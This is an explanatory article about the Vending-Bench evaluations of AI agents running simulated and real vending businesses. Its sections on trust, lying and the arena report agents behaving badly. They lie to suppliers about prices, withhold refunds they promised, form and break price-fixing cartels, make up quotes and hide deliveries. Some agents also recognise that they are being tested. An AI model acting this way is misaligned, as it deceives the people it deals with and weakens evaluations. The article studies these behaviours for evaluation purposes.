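More runs would reduce the margin of error, but they are expensive. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) puts the cost of one simulated year at $810 for GPT-6 Astra, so five runs cost about $4,000. Halving the margin takes about four times as many runs.

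### Too trusting and too suspicious

In the first version of the benchmark, agents often failed because they lost track of the business. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) reports that every model had runs in which it misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or went into a "meltdown" from which it rarely recovered. These failures had no clear relation to when the model's memory filled up.

Newer models fail in more varied ways. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Opus 4.8 as far too trusting. The model sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 had, and in one run it paid more than $9,000 for a "membership".

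Opus 4.8 also accepted prices about twice as high as those Opus 4.7 negotiated, often left its machine mostly empty, and rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run. It did much better when Andon Labs lowered the reasoning setting from "Max" to "High". Andon Labs suspects that at "Max" the model filled its memory with reasoning and so had to replace its history with summaries more often. If so, the score partly reflects how the model handled its memory, rather than gullibility or poor business sense.

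Claude Fable 5.2 had nearly the opposite problem. According to 新智元, it recognised the test and recalled details from the paper about it, including that each product has its own reference price and base level of sales. It suspected that a supplier's bankruptcy was a set-up and that a customer's complaint was a test question. It paid 40% more for the same goods because it bargained weakly and its orders were too small to get wholesale prices.

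Fable 5.2's suspicions were partly right, since the published description of the test mentions dishonest suppliers, bankruptcies and refund demands. But the model seems to have resembled agent A, which avoids frauds but also misses good offers. Andon Labs thinks the model's reluctance to take risks explains only part of its poor result.

### Earning more by lying

Several models also deceived the people they dealt with. Claude Opus 5.5 was paying $1.35 for a soda, and its supplier refused to lower the price. The model then told a competing supplier that it was paying $1.00, and the competitor matched that price.

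Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the text the model could see, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up. This excludes cases where the model had forgotten a price.

Saving 35 cents on each of 3,000 sodas would come to $1,050, about a ninth of Opus 5.5's average balance. But the lie may not account for all of that saving, because the new supplier might have offered less than $1.35 anyway. Researchers could test this by restarting the run just before the email and having the agent negotiate honestly, much as UK AISI replayed the attack by Claude Mythos 5.

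Customers also lost money. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 promised a refund for an expired Snickers bar and then didn't pay it, because "every dollar matters". In a competitive version of the test, Opus 5 paid $8.54 in refunds across six runs, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*.

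That version, Vending-Bench Arena, puts several agents' machines at the same location. The agents can email each other, trade and send payments, but each is scored on its own balance. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that in a July round GPT-5.6 Sol finished with about $7,400, Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of how Sol tried to gain an advantage over the same two rivals. All three were buying drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. When the others agreed, it cut its own price to $2.14. The cut reduced its 65-cent margin by only one cent, and customers in the arena almost always choose the cheapest option. The rivals who kept to the agreement had been deceived, so the arena tests both senses of resistance to deception at once. An agent may therefore have a low balance because it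 believed another agent's promise.

Dishonesty doesn't reliably lead to better results, though. Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all the arena runs and GPT-5.6 Sol broke two, but Opus 5 finished slightly behind. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Claude Fable 5 was the only model to start price-fixing agreements across five arena runs. It finished last of three models, behind GPT-5.5, which never accepted such an agreement.

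The results for single agents don't show a simple connection either. The conduct in this table comes from Andon Labs' observations in both versions of the test:

| Model | Average balance when running alone | Reported conduct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | Lied to suppliers and kept goods it hadn't paid for |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | Invented quotes and took part in or proposed cartels |
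| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, and hid duplicate deliveries |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | Lied to suppliers but rejected price-fixing |
| GPT-5.5 | $7,524 | Quoted real prices to suppliers |

The models with no reported lies rank at the top and the bottom. Andon Labs found no lies to suppliers from Opus 4.8, and it earned less than its predecessors, which fits the idea that honesty reduces earnings. But it also let its machine go empty and paid frauds, which had nothing to do with honesty. GPT-6 Astra shows that a model can do very well here without lying, though it might have earned more by lying.

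A model that rarely deceives on other tests may still act dishonestly when running a business. TechFeed notes that Anthropic said Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models only days before reports of the cartels appeared. Both findings can be correct, because an agent whose instructions mention only its bank balance has a stronger incentive to lie than one answering ordinary questions. Some of the models also identified their setting as a simulation, so it is harder to predict what they would do in a real business.

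### What the final balance adds together

Suppose agents C and D both finish the year with $9,000:

| | Agent C | Agent D |
|---|---|---|
| Starting money | $500 | $500 |
| Items sold | 10,000 | 8,500 |
| Profit per item | $1.00 | $1.10 |
| Total profit on items | $10,000 | $9,350 |
| Fees for the machine | −$730 | −$730 |
| Lost to fraudulent suppliers | −$570 | −$120 |
| Refunds | −$200 | $0 |
| Final balance | $9,000 | $9,000 |

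Agent C kept its machine full and treated customers fairly but was easy to cheat. Agent D planned less well and often ran out of stock. It was careful with suppliers, invented rival quotes to gain an extra ten cents per item, and refused every refund. An owner would want to know which of these agents they were hiring but couldn't learn this from the balance.

C and D would also get different results if suppliers behaved differently. If every supplier were honest, C would finish $450 ahead. If suppliers started checking D's invented quotes and D no longer got its extra ten cents, D would lose $850.

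Andon Labs' logs are detailed enough for testers to report separately the money sent to fraudulent suppliers, the share of genuine suppliers the agent turned away, the days the machine was empty and the number of lies. Testers could also change one condition at a time, for example by telling the agent what demand will be. If its balance then rose sharply, poor judgement of demand had been reducing its earnings.

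### What happened in real shops

Anthropic and Andon Labs have also tried this with a real shop. In Project Vend, a Claude-based agent called Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and served customers. It struggled in the first phase, and Anthropic thinks this was probably because it lacked the right tools. For the second phase, Anthropic gave it better inventory management and a system for tracking customers, suppliers and orders, and added a second agent as chief executive. The results of a real shop therefore depend on the scaffold too.

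A similar shop at a newspaper's offices had a chief executive and started with $1,000. According to Futurism, it was still ruined by purchases that included a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live betta fish.

The simulation largely leaves out customers' attempts to influence the agent. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines whose customers can write to the agent on Slack, a workplace chat program, to ask for new products or place custom orders. Simulated customers choose what to buy mainly by a formula and contact the agent to complain. A real customer can send a friendly, honest request for a game console, and the agent has to recognise that buying it would be bad business. An agent's performance against fraudulent suppliers is little evidence of how well it resists such requests.

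Reputation also matters more in a real office, where a customer who didn't get a refund works next to other customers. Andon Labs doesn't list reputation among the main factors that affect simulated sales. Because only the balance on the last day counts, an agent loses nothing by ruining its relationships with suppliers in the final week.

Andon Labs went further in November 2026 by testing models with real money. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that three models each started five online businesses with $1,000 apiece and no human help. The agents had bank accounts, payment services and web hosting, and had to think of the business ideas themselves.

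Every business in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* lost money. The average loss was $89 for GPT-6.2 Astra, $203 for Claude Fable 5.2 and $256 for Gemini 4 Neon. Astra lost the least but sold nothing, while Fable's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales. One Fable business, which offered funeral programmes, lost $503, about half of Fable's total loss.

Seventy-seven hours is too short to show whether any of the businesses could have become profitable, since advertising costs money before it brings in customers. An agent that left all its money in the bank over that period would have ranked first. Vending-Bench 2 runs for a year and charges a daily fee, so an agent that takes no risks goes bankrupt.
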